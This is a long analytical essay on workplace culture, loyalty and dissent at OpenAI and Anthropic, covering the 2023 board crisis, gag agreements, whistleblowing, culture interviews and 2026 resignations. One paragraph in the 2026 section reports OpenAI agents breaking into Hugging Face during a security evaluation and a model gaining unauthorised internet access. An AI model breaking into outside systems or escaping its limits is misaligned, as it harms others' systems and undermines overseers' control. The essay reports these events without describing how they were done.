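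Hao also found that employees worked long hours, talked about work through meals and social hours, and treated AI research as an identity. She described a company obsessed with secrecy, its image and the loyalty of its staff. Many of her sources insisted on anonymity because they were not authorized to speak or feared retaliation. Some outside researchers thought the article had the tone of a hit piece but lacked the revelations to justify it. The promotion criteria are the strongest evidence because they are written rules, while "scripture" is Hao's own comparison.

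### "Feel the AGI"

Sutskever, the chief scientist, seems to have been the main source of OpenAI's rituals. In November 2023 Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* that he had led employees in chanting "Feel the AGI!" at a holiday party, and that staff had made the phrase into a Slack emoji. According to two people familiar with the event, he also burned a wooden effigy at a leadership retreat, which he had commissioned to represent an AI at odds with human interests. Many people would have heard the chant and could easily have contradicted a false report of it.

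*OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) recounts that in 2023 Sutskever told his scientists they would build a bunker before releasing AGI, because governments would want the technology so badly that its makers would need protection. Entering the bunker would be optional. The account comes from Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), which draws on interviews with some 90 current and former employees and attributes the remark to people who were present. One researcher who was there told Hao that a group of people, including Sutskever, believed AGI would bring about "literally a rapture".

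The researcher's comment shows that at least one person in the room did not count himself among the believers. The company was also having some fun when it turned the chant into an emoji. Some of the people chanting were probably mixing belief and irony, as Kunda's engineers did. The reports are good evidence that Sutskever held these rituals, but they can't show what the crowd felt.

The meaning of the slogan changed as it spread. Sutskever had used it to caution colleagues about the risks of AGI. When Jan Leike, who led a team working on how to control future AI, resigned in May 2024, he wrote that OpenAI had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. He urged his remaining colleagues to learn to feel the AGI and act with appropriate gravity. Since then the phrase has appeared on plaques and merchandise at the office as a cheerful promise of abundance, although OpenAI's careers page still mentions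 both the upside and the downside of AGI. The slogan's spread resembles Weber's routinisation, but much of Sutskever's warning seems to have been lost.

### Five days in November 2023

By autumn 2023, Sutskever thought that AGI was close and that Altman, the chief executive, should not be in charge of it. Although Sutskever was a founder and the chief scientist, he did not think he could say this openly at work. In memos to three fellow board members, he accused Altman of misleading executives and the board. The memos contained about 70 pages of internal messages and personnel documents, including phone photographs of a screen, apparently taken to avoid detection on company devices. He sent them as disappearing messages, and one recipient remembered him as terrified.

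OpenAI's unusual structure gave his complaint force. A nonprofit board controlled the business and had a duty to the mission rather than to investors, so it could dismiss the chief executive even if that damaged the company.

| Date in November 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 17 | The board removes Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, becomes interim chief executive. Brockman and several researchers resign. |
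| Saturday 18 | Board members discuss bringing Altman back. |
| Sunday 19 | Talks fail. The board appoints Emmett Shear, former head of the video site Twitch, and dozens of employees announce that they are leaving. |
| Monday 20 | Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offers to hire Altman and anyone who follows him. In a letter to the board, 745 of about 770 employees threaten to go unless it resigns and reinstates him. |
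| Tuesday 21 | Late in the evening, OpenAI announces an agreement for Altman to return under a new board. |

About 97% of the staff had signed. The new board hired a law firm to investigate. In March 2024 the board announced that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", but it did not publish a written report.

People still disagree about why the board removed Altman. The blogger Simon Willison, in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, thought *The Atlantic*'s reporting strongly supported the theory of a deep split over commercial speed and safety. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes Hao's later account that Altman had seemingly tried to get around safety processes, and that the board had found him less than forthcoming on several matters. But Shear denied that the board had removed Altman over a disagreement about safety, and the board's public complaint was about his candour.

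### Why nearly everyone signed

The letter's signatories and the board both appealed to OpenAI's mission but reached opposite conclusions. The signatories accused the board of lacking competence, judgement and care for "our mission and employees". They also objected that board members had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The board could defend that view from the charter, in which OpenAI had promised to count its mission as fulfilled if its work helped others to achieve it. For most employees, however, the mission and the company had become hard to separate.

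Loyalty to the mission doesn't easily explain the threat to join Microsoft, an ordinary corporation with no similar charter. A believer might reply that the team mattered more than the company's legal form, and that keeping the team together gave AGI the best chance of going well. The threat may also have been partly a bluff, since some employees later told *Business Insider* that hardly anyone wanted to work at Microsoft.

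Many people liked and trusted Altman. Before most signers had signed the letter, dozens of employees announced they were leaving, and others answered his posts with heart emojis to show they would follow him. But some of the apparent loyalty may have come from fear. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, later said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support him. She had an interest in giving that explanation, just as Altman's allies had an interest in calling the removal a coup.

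Employees also had a financial reason to sign. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would have let many of them cash out millions of dollars. It put the deal on hold after Altman's removal and suggested that it would go ahead only if he came back. The sale can't explain every signature, because nearly all the recently hired employees must have signed too, and they had little or nothing to sell yet. But they had also been promised shares, which would be worth far less if the company collapsed.

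Colleagues also pressured some people who hesitated, imploring them to sign in calls and messages. The letter had about 500 names on Monday morning, and by then anyone could see that it was gaining support. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that such a count may reveal little about opinion. Suppose ten engineers differ only in how many others must sign before they do. The first needs nobody, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to nine. All ten sign. If the second engineer needs two others instead of one, only the first signs, although the other nine have the same views as before.

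Joining a majority can also be sensible. If 700 colleagues are leaving, an engineer who stays will have a job at a nearly empty company, whatever she thinks of Altman. The board had kept its evidence secret and given only one vague reason, so employees had little information to support its decision. A reasonable person could have concluded that four directors were wrecking a valuable organisation and could not explain why.

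Sutskever's signature on the letter shows that signing was weak evidence of belief. He had written the memos, voted to remove Altman and defended the removal to staff, yet on Monday he signed and apologised. He later testified that he had thought OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. Murati, who had supplied material for the memos, also signed. Because two of the people most worried about Altman's conduct signed a demand for his return, we can't tell from the other 743 signatures how many people trusted him.

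A summary of *Empire of AI* on Pedro Doria's wiki lists loyalty, fear for equity and fear for the mission among staff's motives. Most employees probably felt more than one of these. I think fear that the company would collapse mattered most, because believers in the mission, shareholders and people who liked their colleagues all shared it.

### The agreements that departing staff signed

Colleagues' disapproval is a normative limit on speech. OpenAI also imposed a legal one. In May 2024, six months after the letter, Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Anyone who refused, or who signed and broke the promise, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned through their work. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed.

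For many people this stake was worth more than everything else they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign. He said he expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. Few people could afford to lose that much, and a critic with children or a mortgage might reasonably have signed.

Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision and that it embarrassed him. *Vox* then published company documents that contained such provisions and carried his signature. The documents made his explanation harder to accept, though they don't prove he had read the clauses. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

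The company did not need to enforce the clause for it to work. A former employee deciding whether to give an interview would have thought about what she could lose, and if she declined, the public would have heard nothing. The secrecy made this worse, because current staff could take former colleagues' silence as a good sign, which may have affected what they thought of the company.

Withdrawing the agreements did not remove every restraint. Former employees still had to keep OpenAI's technical and commercial secrets, and those who kept their shares would lose money if public criticism lowered the company's value. Some had probably stayed silent because, as one commentator on the affair guessed, there was no single scandal to reveal, only many smaller problems that had added up to a decision to leave.

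### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind, a rival laboratory. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, since these mainly protect people who report illegal acts and many of the risks of AI were not yet subject to any law. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

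- to make no agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks;
- to let staff raise such concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
- to support a culture of open criticism, as long as people protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against someone who goes public after other channels have failed.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and already had an anonymous hotline. But all four signatories who still worked there withheld their names. The company had dropped its threat to former employees' equity less than two weeks earlier, so the four evidently feared something else, such as dismissal, a stalled career or colleagues' anger.

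Leopold Aschenbrenner's case gave them some reason to be careful. OpenAI dismissed him that spring, saying he had leaked information. He said he had shared a harmless document with outside researchers for comment, and that the company had earlier reprimanded him for sending board members a memo about weak security. By his account, a lawyer who questioned him before the dismissal asked about his loyalty to the company and what he had done during the November crisis. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but colleagues who heard his version might well have hesitated to write a similar memo.

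California has since given some of these employees legal protection through SB 53, its frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026. Developers of frontier models may not use contracts or policies to stop covered employees from reporting certain dangers, and may not punish them for doing so. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their supervisor or a colleague with the power to investigate, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

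These rules cover less than the letter asked for. The protections for "covered employees" apply to people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who notices something alarming may not qualify. The protections also don't include a right to tell a journalist. The law does little for someone with a vague but important doubt, such as a feeling that the company is moving too fast, and no statute can stop colleagues from socially excluding an employee who raises concerns.

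### Missionaries and mercenaries

In the summer of 2025, Meta hired several OpenAI researchers by making them extremely large offers. Altman wrote to the remaining researchers that "missionaries will beat mercenaries". He predicted that Meta's approach would cause deep cultural problems and said OpenAI was the best place for people who wanted to build AGI.

The contrast gave leaving a moral meaning. Comparing job offers is ordinary, but after this message a researcher might have worried that accepting the larger one would mark her as a mercenary. The message also made it more awkward to leave for reasons unrelated to money. Some earlier departures, including those of the staff who left to found Anthropic, fit neither label.

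Altman appealed to researchers' financial interests as well as their devotion. In the same message, he told them that OpenAI's shares had more room to rise than Meta's and that the company was reviewing pay across the research organisation. People can believe in a purpose and still want a fair share of the proceeds, but the financial rewards make their belief hard to measure. When a company's shares rise as its mission succeeds, most employees never have to choose between the two. Kokotajlo did have to choose, which makes his conviction unusually easy to see.

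### What insiders described in 2025

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer and start-up founder, worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025 and published a long account soon after he left. Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI’s Culture of Secrets and Chaos* summarises it. When he asked about the next quarter's plan, colleagues told him there wasn't one. Small groups started projects without asking permission, and three or four prototypes of Codex, the company's coding agent, existed before managers decided to launch one.

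His team then built the product in seven weeks. He worked until eleven or midnight most nights, got up at half past five with a newborn and was back in the office at seven. "Every week counted," he wrote. Competition in coding tools was real, but he did not describe how a one-month delay would have harmed anyone outside the company. Nobody seems to have forced these hours on him, and he remembered the launch with pride.

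OpenAI controlled information much more tightly than it controlled employees' initiative. Engineers could not discuss their work in detail with outsiders, and the company divided its Slack into areas with different permissions. French-Owen regularly learned about the company's products from the press. Secrecy protects valuable research, as it did at Livermore, but it also means that few employees can check for themselves what the company as a whole is doing. Willison (2025), in *Reflections on OpenAI*, quotes French-Owen's comparison of the early company to Los Alamos. French-Owen describes OpenAI as a group of scientists and tinkerers who then happened to create a hugely popular consumer app.

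French-Owen insisted that the people he met were trying to do the right thing. He saw more work on practical risks, such as abuse, political manipulation, biological weapons and self-harm, than on theoretical ones, such as an AI that seeks power or rapidly improves itself. His account is useful because he was neither a disillusioned safety researcher nor a spokesman. But he spent only a year at OpenAI, mostly on one exciting product, and like others who chose to join in 2024, he had already decided that the work was worth doing.

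Departures may partly explain which risks he heard about. In August, Fortune (2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. Another Fortune (2024) article reported that hundreds of people had joined since the launch of ChatGPT, many of them from product, sales and marketing. When a company loses one group and hires the other, conversations at lunch will change even if nobody changes their mind. The Stanford researchers found a similar loss of long-serving staff at start-ups that changed the terms on which people had joined.

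Fidji Simo, who joined in 2025 to run OpenAI's products, saw more continuity. Her *Joining OpenAI at 10*, written for the company's tenth anniversary, described a thoughtful culture in which researchers followed their own interests and refined ideas through open debate. Staff often argued about whether even a widely successful product would distract from the mission. The company's leaders were still considering the question in 2026. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman discussed whether having a billion users was a disadvantage.

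Simo wrote that at other companies a separate team checks safety just before launch, while at OpenAI safety is "everyone's job". This helps because the people who build a system usually know best how it can fail. But when everyone is responsible for a problem, it may be unclear who can stop a launch, a weakness DEC's engineers would have recognised. She also wrote that OpenAI expects ideas "to look wrong before they're proven right". The company has earned some of this confidence, since many experts dismissed AGI and doubted that larger models would keep improving. But an employee who has learned to expect this may take outside criticism as a sign that the company is on the right track.

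Simo was an executive writing for the public, so her account was likely to be favourable, but it agrees with French-Owen's on researchers' freedom, the company's speed and employees' sincerity. Hao judged that sincerity more harshly, telling Big Think that the mission puts "blinkers" on employees. Both views can be true, because sincere people can overlook things, but showing that the mission was the cause would require evidence of specific questions that staff failed to consider.

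Staff have at times used the mission against the company. In October 2025 OpenAI's lawyers sent legal demands for documents to several nonprofit groups that had criticised it. Joshua Achiam, then its head of mission alignment, objected publicly, saying that this was "possibly a risk to my whole career". He argued that a company with a duty to humanity should not become a frightening power. He kept a senior position and later appeared in a talk on OpenAI's forum as its chief futurist. At least one senior employee could therefore criticise the company publicly and stay, though he had been far from sure of this beforehand. In 2026 some OpenAI employees went further and signed an open letter backing Anthropic, a direct competitor, in its dispute with the US military over the use of AI.

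### Growth and new rules in 2026

New Savanna (2026) quotes a former employee who joined when OpenAI had 250 people and saw it grow towards 2,000. OpenAI had about 770 employees at the time of the letter, just over 3,000 when French-Owen left and about 4,500 in 2026. Even if nobody had left since November 2023, the people who were there that week would make up only 17% of the staff. According to MokaHR, a recruitment company that cites the *Financial Times*, OpenAI plans to grow to 8,000, including "technical ambassadors" who will help businesses use its models. Many employees now do work that is common at large software companies.

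The official statement of purpose has changed too. In April, Altman (2026) published *Our principles*, which kept the mission sentence almost word for word but named AGI only twice, compared with twelve times in the charter. It put more emphasis on giving people access to AI and on spreading power widely. It omitted the promise to stop competing with a rival that is close to AGI. Instead, Altman expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This is vaguer and gives employees no specific condition to cite. It is arguably also more realistic, because several companies are now close together at the frontier and none has an obvious claim to the others' help. Altman invited "an enormous amount of scrutiny" and promised to be open about changes to the principles.

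Events soon tested the part about not proceeding. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI paused some training in August, and in September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days after one of them gained limited access to the internet. Outsiders know about these weeks mainly from the company and from METR, an independent evaluator that investigated how the agents behaved. They know much less about how staff argued over the pauses, or whether someone junior had asked for one earlier. But the company's leaders had come to see stopping as a serious option, and in November Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to AI's capabilities.

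OpenAI also added rules. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) introduced safety cases, written arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for its next use. A model now needs one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. These reviews are closer to the gatekeeping that Simo had contrasted with OpenAI's culture a year earlier. The process may also make some objections easier to voice, since pointing out a gap in a safety case takes less courage than telling colleagues on a mission that they are going too fast.

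## Anthropic: a company built around the danger of its own product

Some of OpenAI's staff decided long before 2026 that they could not trust the company with AGI. The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with five others in 2021. Anthropic makes the AI model Claude, and its leaders warn that Claude's successors, or those of a rival model, could kill everyone. An Anthropic engineer who called the product a danger to the world would be repeating the company's reason for existing, whereas an engineer who said the same at DEC or Apple would have been attacking the company.

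Several former employees told Nolan (2026), for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the founders thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted to control such a powerful technology. Personal quarrels also mattered. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* reports that Sam Altman's biographer, Keach Hagey, found plenty of evidence for the official story, but also for slights and power struggles, especially between Dario Amodei and Greg Brockman. According to 赵, in *他预言AI将毁灭人类，却仍在全力建造它*, someone who often dealt with the founders recalled that fear of Altman was the battle cry that united them.

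### The argument for building it

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top". He defended it in October 2026 in a long public reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Together with what he has told staff over the years, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Somebody will build AI that surpasses people, whether or not any particular company takes part.
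2. The result could be catastrophic, and how it turns out depends partly on how the builders behave.
3. A company that builds AI carefully and still succeeds commercially raises the standard for the whole industry, and it has far more influence if its own models are among the most capable.
4. People who fear the technology should therefore be among those building it, and should stay at the frontier.

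Fear of AI supports only the second step. Someone more frightened than Amodei could reject the first step and campaign for a ban, or reject the third and work for a regulator. Talk of danger is therefore not dissent at Anthropic, because the company and the people who want to shut it down agree about the danger and disagree about the other steps.

The third step also resembles the sentence in OpenAI's charter about having to be at the cutting edge. Anthropic's founders seem to have kept the premise they had worked under at OpenAI but changed their minds about who should act on it.

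Before GPT-3 was trained, Amodei's safety team at OpenAI worried that the language model might reach AGI, and this delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft by several months. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile in The Information, describes the episode. GPT-3 came nowhere near AGI. A delay of a few months was reasonable if the team really could not rule out AGI, but the episode is a reason to treat the founders' fears as forecasts that may be wrong, like anyone else's.

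### The culture interview

Ouchi thought it was safer for a firm to select people who already held its values than to train people to adopt them. Anthropic has worked hard at selection. Nolan reports that most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, and that many were effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that uses evidence and reason to try to do the most good.

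Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes at length from a November 2026 Washington Post report. The newspaper interviewed over a dozen people who knew the company's culture, including several current or former employees. Anthropic gave candidates a "culture interview", even for back-office and policy jobs. A hiring manager texted one unsuccessful candidate that it was a bit of an "are you ready for the cult" interview. The manager was presumably joking, with the sort of detachment Kunda's engineers showed, but the joke suggests that people at the company knew how the interview might look.

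For the Fortune report, Nolan spoke about the company's internal culture with three former employees and two other people familiar with it. People who talk to reporters are probably more critical than average, and both groups are very small compared with a staff of more than 5,000. Their accounts are much better evidence that a practice exists than evidence of how most employees feel about it.

In *Scoop*, an article for Axios, Mills (2026) reports that one applicant remembered being asked in the interview how they would feel if Anthropic someday gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. A former employee said Anthropic suggests questions to its interviewers but doesn't fully script them. Candidates also have to describe a moral quandary they have faced. Daniela Amodei says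 the company has had a culture interview since its first day, but two former employees said the stock question was added later, and anonymous posts by candidates mention it from 2025.

When Anthropic was small and its shares might have ended up worthless, few people would have joined just for the money. Once the shares were valuable, the company had to work out who had come for the mission. By August 2026, Amodei was questioning whether newer employees had joined for the right reasons, according to a source familiar with the matter.

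An interview is a weak way to find out whether applicants would accept the loss of their stock. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 of 100 qualified applicants would accept it and the other 50 only say they would. An interviewer believes 45 of the sincere applicants and 10 of the insincere ones, so 82% of the 55 who pass are sincere. If the insincere applicants rehearse and the interviewer believes 40 of them, only 53% of the 85 who pass are sincere, hardly better than the 50% expected from choosing at random. Some candidates do rehearse. Mills cites a Bloomberg report that some pay thousands of dollars for coaching or mock interviews with engineers from top AI companies.

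The question may even count against candid applicants. One person wrote on Blind, a site where employees post anonymously, that they had honestly said they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that they wanted to do good while building a sustainable business. The interviewer did not seem to like the answer, though it was reasonable, since hardly anybody would be happy to lose a fortune. If Anthropic rejects people for saying so, it will hire some who are more devoted and some who are only better at guessing what to say.

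Even so, the interview may influence people who pass it. Before their first day, they have to imagine the company stopping for safety and tell a future colleague that they could accept that. Stopping then becomes a real possibility to them, as it was not for Mara at the ambulance company. They also learn early how people at Anthropic talk about money.

### Pledging the shares away

Ivan Vendrov joined Anthropic in a junior role in late 2022. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls a recruiter asking whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, and adding that all the co-founders had made the pledge. He said yes, though he could not quite tell whether the job depended on his answer.

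A pledge is better evidence of belief than an interview answer because keeping it costs money. But candidates pay nothing when they make the pledge, and those who think a job offer may depend on it have a selfish reason to agree. The founders' pledges are more informative because nobody could have refused them a job. Amodei has repeatedly promised to give away 80% of his wealth, and Mills notes that he was still on course to become one of the richest people in the world.

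Pledges also change why an employee cares about the share price. Suppose she holds shares worth $9 million and has promised two-thirds of them to charities that save lives. If the price doubles, she gains $3 million and the charities gain $6 million. She gains less than she would without the pledge, so greed should affect her judgement less. But she now has a moral reason to want the company to prosper, and a decision that halves its value would seem to take money from people who need it. The pledge may therefore make it harder for her to conclude that the company should slow down.

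### Essays, memos and "vision quests"

In February 2026 Amodei said on a podcast that he probably spent "a third, maybe 40%" of his time making sure Anthropic's culture was good. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes how in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*. Twice a month he talks to the company for an hour, with a document of three or four pages, on anything from product strategy to geopolitics. A large fraction of the staff attend in person or by video. During the week he answers employees' questions and posts his thoughts on his own Slack channel. He says he is unfiltered with staff and avoids "corpo speak".

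If Amodei works fifty hours a week, 40% of his time is twenty hours. The talks can take up only a little of that, even with preparation, so most of it presumably goes to writing and ordinary management. But someone who has attended every talk for three years has heard about seventy hours of his views, which is more lecture time than many university courses have.

Staff call the talks "Dario Vision Quests", or DVQs. Amodei resisted the name at first because it sounded psychedelic, then began using it himself. The engineers Kunda studied kept some distance from their company by joking about it, which is harder to do with a joke the chief executive has adopted. But some staff also make sharper jokes, according to The Information's profile, teasing Amodei for having "Sama derangement syndrome", after Altman's nickname. They can evidently laugh at his fear of OpenAI, a fear that helped motivate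 the company's founding.

The Washington Post concluded that Amodei's output had established a set of beliefs that people inside the company treat as obvious, urgent and righteous. These include the beliefs that AI will inevitably supersede humans, that the United States must limit China's AI development, and that Claude might be conscious. The first two could be used for premise control, although Amodei states them as openly as OpenAI did in its charter, and he takes questions. It is unclear how often anyone disputes them, or whether he has changed a decision as a result.

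In a 2022 memo, Amodei told staff that he saw a 20 to 30 percent chance that AGI would destroy or permanently stunt humanity, and that truly capable AI seemed more dangerous than nuclear weapons. But in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) warns against "doomerism", by which he means both believing that doom is inevitable and thinking about AI in a "quasi-religious" way. He complains that some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 called for extreme actions without evidence to justify them. The essay was for the public and set no rules for employees, but staff who read it could infer that their chief executive welcomed sober estimates of the chance of extinction and distrusted people who drew drastic conclusions from them.

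One of Anthropic's investors nevertheless described Amodei as more like a religious leader than a chief executive. The profile in The Information helps explain the comparison. At a private meeting with investors and advisers earlier in 2026, a director suggested an advertising campaign about the good that AI could do, for example in discovering drugs. Amodei refused on the spot, because he thought AI raised more existential questions than earlier technologies. During the football World Cup, the company instead ran a television advertisement that opened with gloomy images, including a row of gravestones. The story is modest evidence that Amodei means what he says, since he rejected advice to present a more hopeful image, though a sceptic could say that gloom is simply Anthropic's brand.

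Amodei has also said that everyone at Anthropic has faith that "everyone else there is working for the right reason". This faith may affect daily work more than any particular belief about AI. Colleagues who trust one another's motives can disagree about a launch without suspecting greed, but that trust also makes it awkward to admit to working there for a different reason.

### What a junior employee remembered

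Vendrov's memoir describes a lunch at which someone said, "We're all here because we're worried about x-risk", meaning the risk that AI wipes out humanity. One of Vendrov's teammates said that some of them were there because the technology was really cool and they wanted to build cool things with it. After an awkward pause, the first speaker nodded and the conversation moved on.

Vendrov acknowledges the limits of these scenes, which took place between October 2022 and May 2023. He wrote very little down at the time, so the dialogue gives the gist of what people said, and he changed some identifying details. He says the memoir describes one person in a junior role, not "what Anthropic is like". He also says he favoured emotionally intense moments because they are easier to remember and because sharing them does not violate the spirit of the confidentiality agreements he signed. As a result,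 readers learn a lot about how he felt and very little about the technical decisions he was unhappy with.

The teammate's only punishment was a pause, which is about the mildest sanction there is. Elsewhere people have hesitated to mention bad news, but here a cheerful remark caused the pause. When the journalist Kevin Roose visited the company in July 2023, he found that dread was a dominant theme of conversation. Willison (2023) quotes him comparing himself to a food writer at a trendy restaurant whose kitchen staff only want to talk about food poisoning. In an office like that, an engineer who enjoyed her work and slept well might not have said so.

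Money was another delicate subject. One evening the company surprised staff with a sushi chef. The next day a co-founder wrote on Slack that the meal had made him uncomfortable, that they were not there to get rich and eat caviar, and that he would have preferred rice and beans. The circuit-board workers Barker studied turned their values into rules about lateness, whereas this co-founder publicly applied a value to a meal without making a rule.

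Vendrov had doubts about the work almost from the start. He had expected to help decide how Anthropic would use its models for good, but found that the company had already made most of those decisions. It was pursuing dull products such as automated customer support to earn revenue, so that it could raise more money to train bigger models and do more research. This plan followed from the company's founding argument. Each step makes sense if the company has to stay at the frontier, but it took more steps to connect a customer-service bot with saving the world than Kennedy's engineers needed to connect their work with the Moon landing.

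He also did not see how Anthropic's approach to making its models helpful and honest would work for much more powerful systems. Yet his colleagues were brilliant, and he found the leadership "very responsive to criticism". He reminded himself that he tended to like his own grand theories too much and set aside his doubts. By mid-December a friend could see that he was unhappy. He felt intuitively that the company was not doing what mattered, but he could not win any argument about it. He resolved to work harder, develop better arguments and find stronger evidence.

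An employee who loses every argument may be wrong. Vendrov considered this possibility, and it would be unfair to call his open-mindedness a symptom of control. But his colleagues had been defending the strategy for longer than he had been criticising it, and had probably met most of his objections before. Their agreement was also weaker evidence for the strategy than it must have seemed. If one researcher in twenty finds an argument convincing, and a company hires only from that group, everybody at lunch will agree with it.

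Like DEC's engineers, Vendrov blamed his own preparation for his failure to persuade people. Leaders who answer criticism politely and well can unintentionally lead critics to blame themselves in this way. People whose managers shout at them, as Nokia's did, remain privately certain that they were right, whereas a good reply makes them reconsider, as it usually should.

When he told his manager that he was not getting to work on the projects he believed in, the manager did not argue, but advised him to work more hours so that he could do both those and what the organisation needed. "I guess this is what a high performance environment looks like," he wrote in his journal. At two o'clock one morning he lay awake worrying about the company's AI assistant. He had come to see it as a traumatised bureaucrat, a character that would suit the powerful, and he feared a world full of them. He talked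 about this by phone with someone from Twitter whom he had never met. An objection like that would have been hard to raise at work, because he could not say exactly why this was bad or what the company should do instead. The high-technology employees Detert and Edmondson studied had an unwritten rule that you need solid data or a solution before you speak.

In a companion essay, *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, Vendrov (2026) argues that Anthropic accumulates power as long as its members can still see themselves as the good guys, or at least as better than Altman. He thinks many of them sincerely pursue the good, and that the company has made serious sacrifices to live up to its self-image. But he thinks an organisation of thousands can coordinate only on looking good to people it respects. An employee who left in 2026 similarly described to the Washington Post a pervasive feeling that "because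 we're doing it responsibly, it's responsible to acquire more power".

The theory is more believable because two former employees independently noticed the same thing, though both had left the company and may have had friends and opinions in common. It is also hard to test, because Vendrov can explain any sacrifice Anthropic makes as a wish to look good and any failure to make one as a wish for power. A sacrifice that neither outsiders nor most staff ever heard about would be evidence against him, but outsiders would have difficulty finding one.

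### Coxon resigns and Hubinger agrees

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of "gambling with our lives". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

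*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. In his account, researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He did not think private companies should be making this decision alone.

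Anthropic's staff must stay six months before any of their shares vest, so Coxon gave up his equity by leaving after four. In a second article, *Scoop*, he told Mills (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Like Daniel Kokotajlo at OpenAI, he accepted a financial loss over his opinion, which makes it easier to believe he held it. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which would presumably lose value too if governments acted on his warning.

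Coxon had known the company for only four months, and in the same interview he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that the race would make it cut corners later. He also mentioned what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. He was criticizing the premise about rivals rather than the premise about danger. The joke about Sama derangement syndrome had the same target, but Coxon also concluded that the paranoia could help to justify pushing ahead.

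The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment science, or how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". His own estimate of the chance was more than 10% within the next decade. He thought the company was doing what it could, but admitted that it still had no plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, and was not clearly on the way to finding one.

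Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, notes that a second serving employee, Samuel Marks, backed Coxon, and that both employees did so as individuals. Marks leads work on overseeing AI systems that are too capable for people to check directly. He wrote that the people closest to the technology were the most alarmed, and argued that they kept building it because of competition.

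The first half of Hubinger's reply took less courage than it might seem, because Amodei had been telling staff for years that AI could destroy humanity. Anthropic later warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus for its share offering. An employee who says AI might kill everyone is stating the company's position. She may even be helping the company, since some sceptics think AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon anticipated this suspicion and insisted the fears were not a marketing stunt.

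The second half is more impressive because Anthropic presents itself as the careful company and was preparing to sell shares when Hubinger, who was responsible for the research, said publicly that it had no plan for the hardest part of the problem. Middle managers at Nokia, by contrast, would not tell their own executives that a phone was six months late. Anthropic's culture had not taught Hubinger to hide bad news about his own work, and this is some of the best evidence from any of these companies that a strong mission can make it easier to tell an uncomfortable truth.

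But Hubinger agreed with only part of what Coxon had said. He confirmed the danger and the lack of a plan, but he said Anthropic was trying its best and did not call for it to stop. Coxon said as he left that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly. Their two posts suggest, but cannot prove, that a current employee can say how bad things are, while someone who concludes that the company should not be doing this at all will probably leave before saying so.

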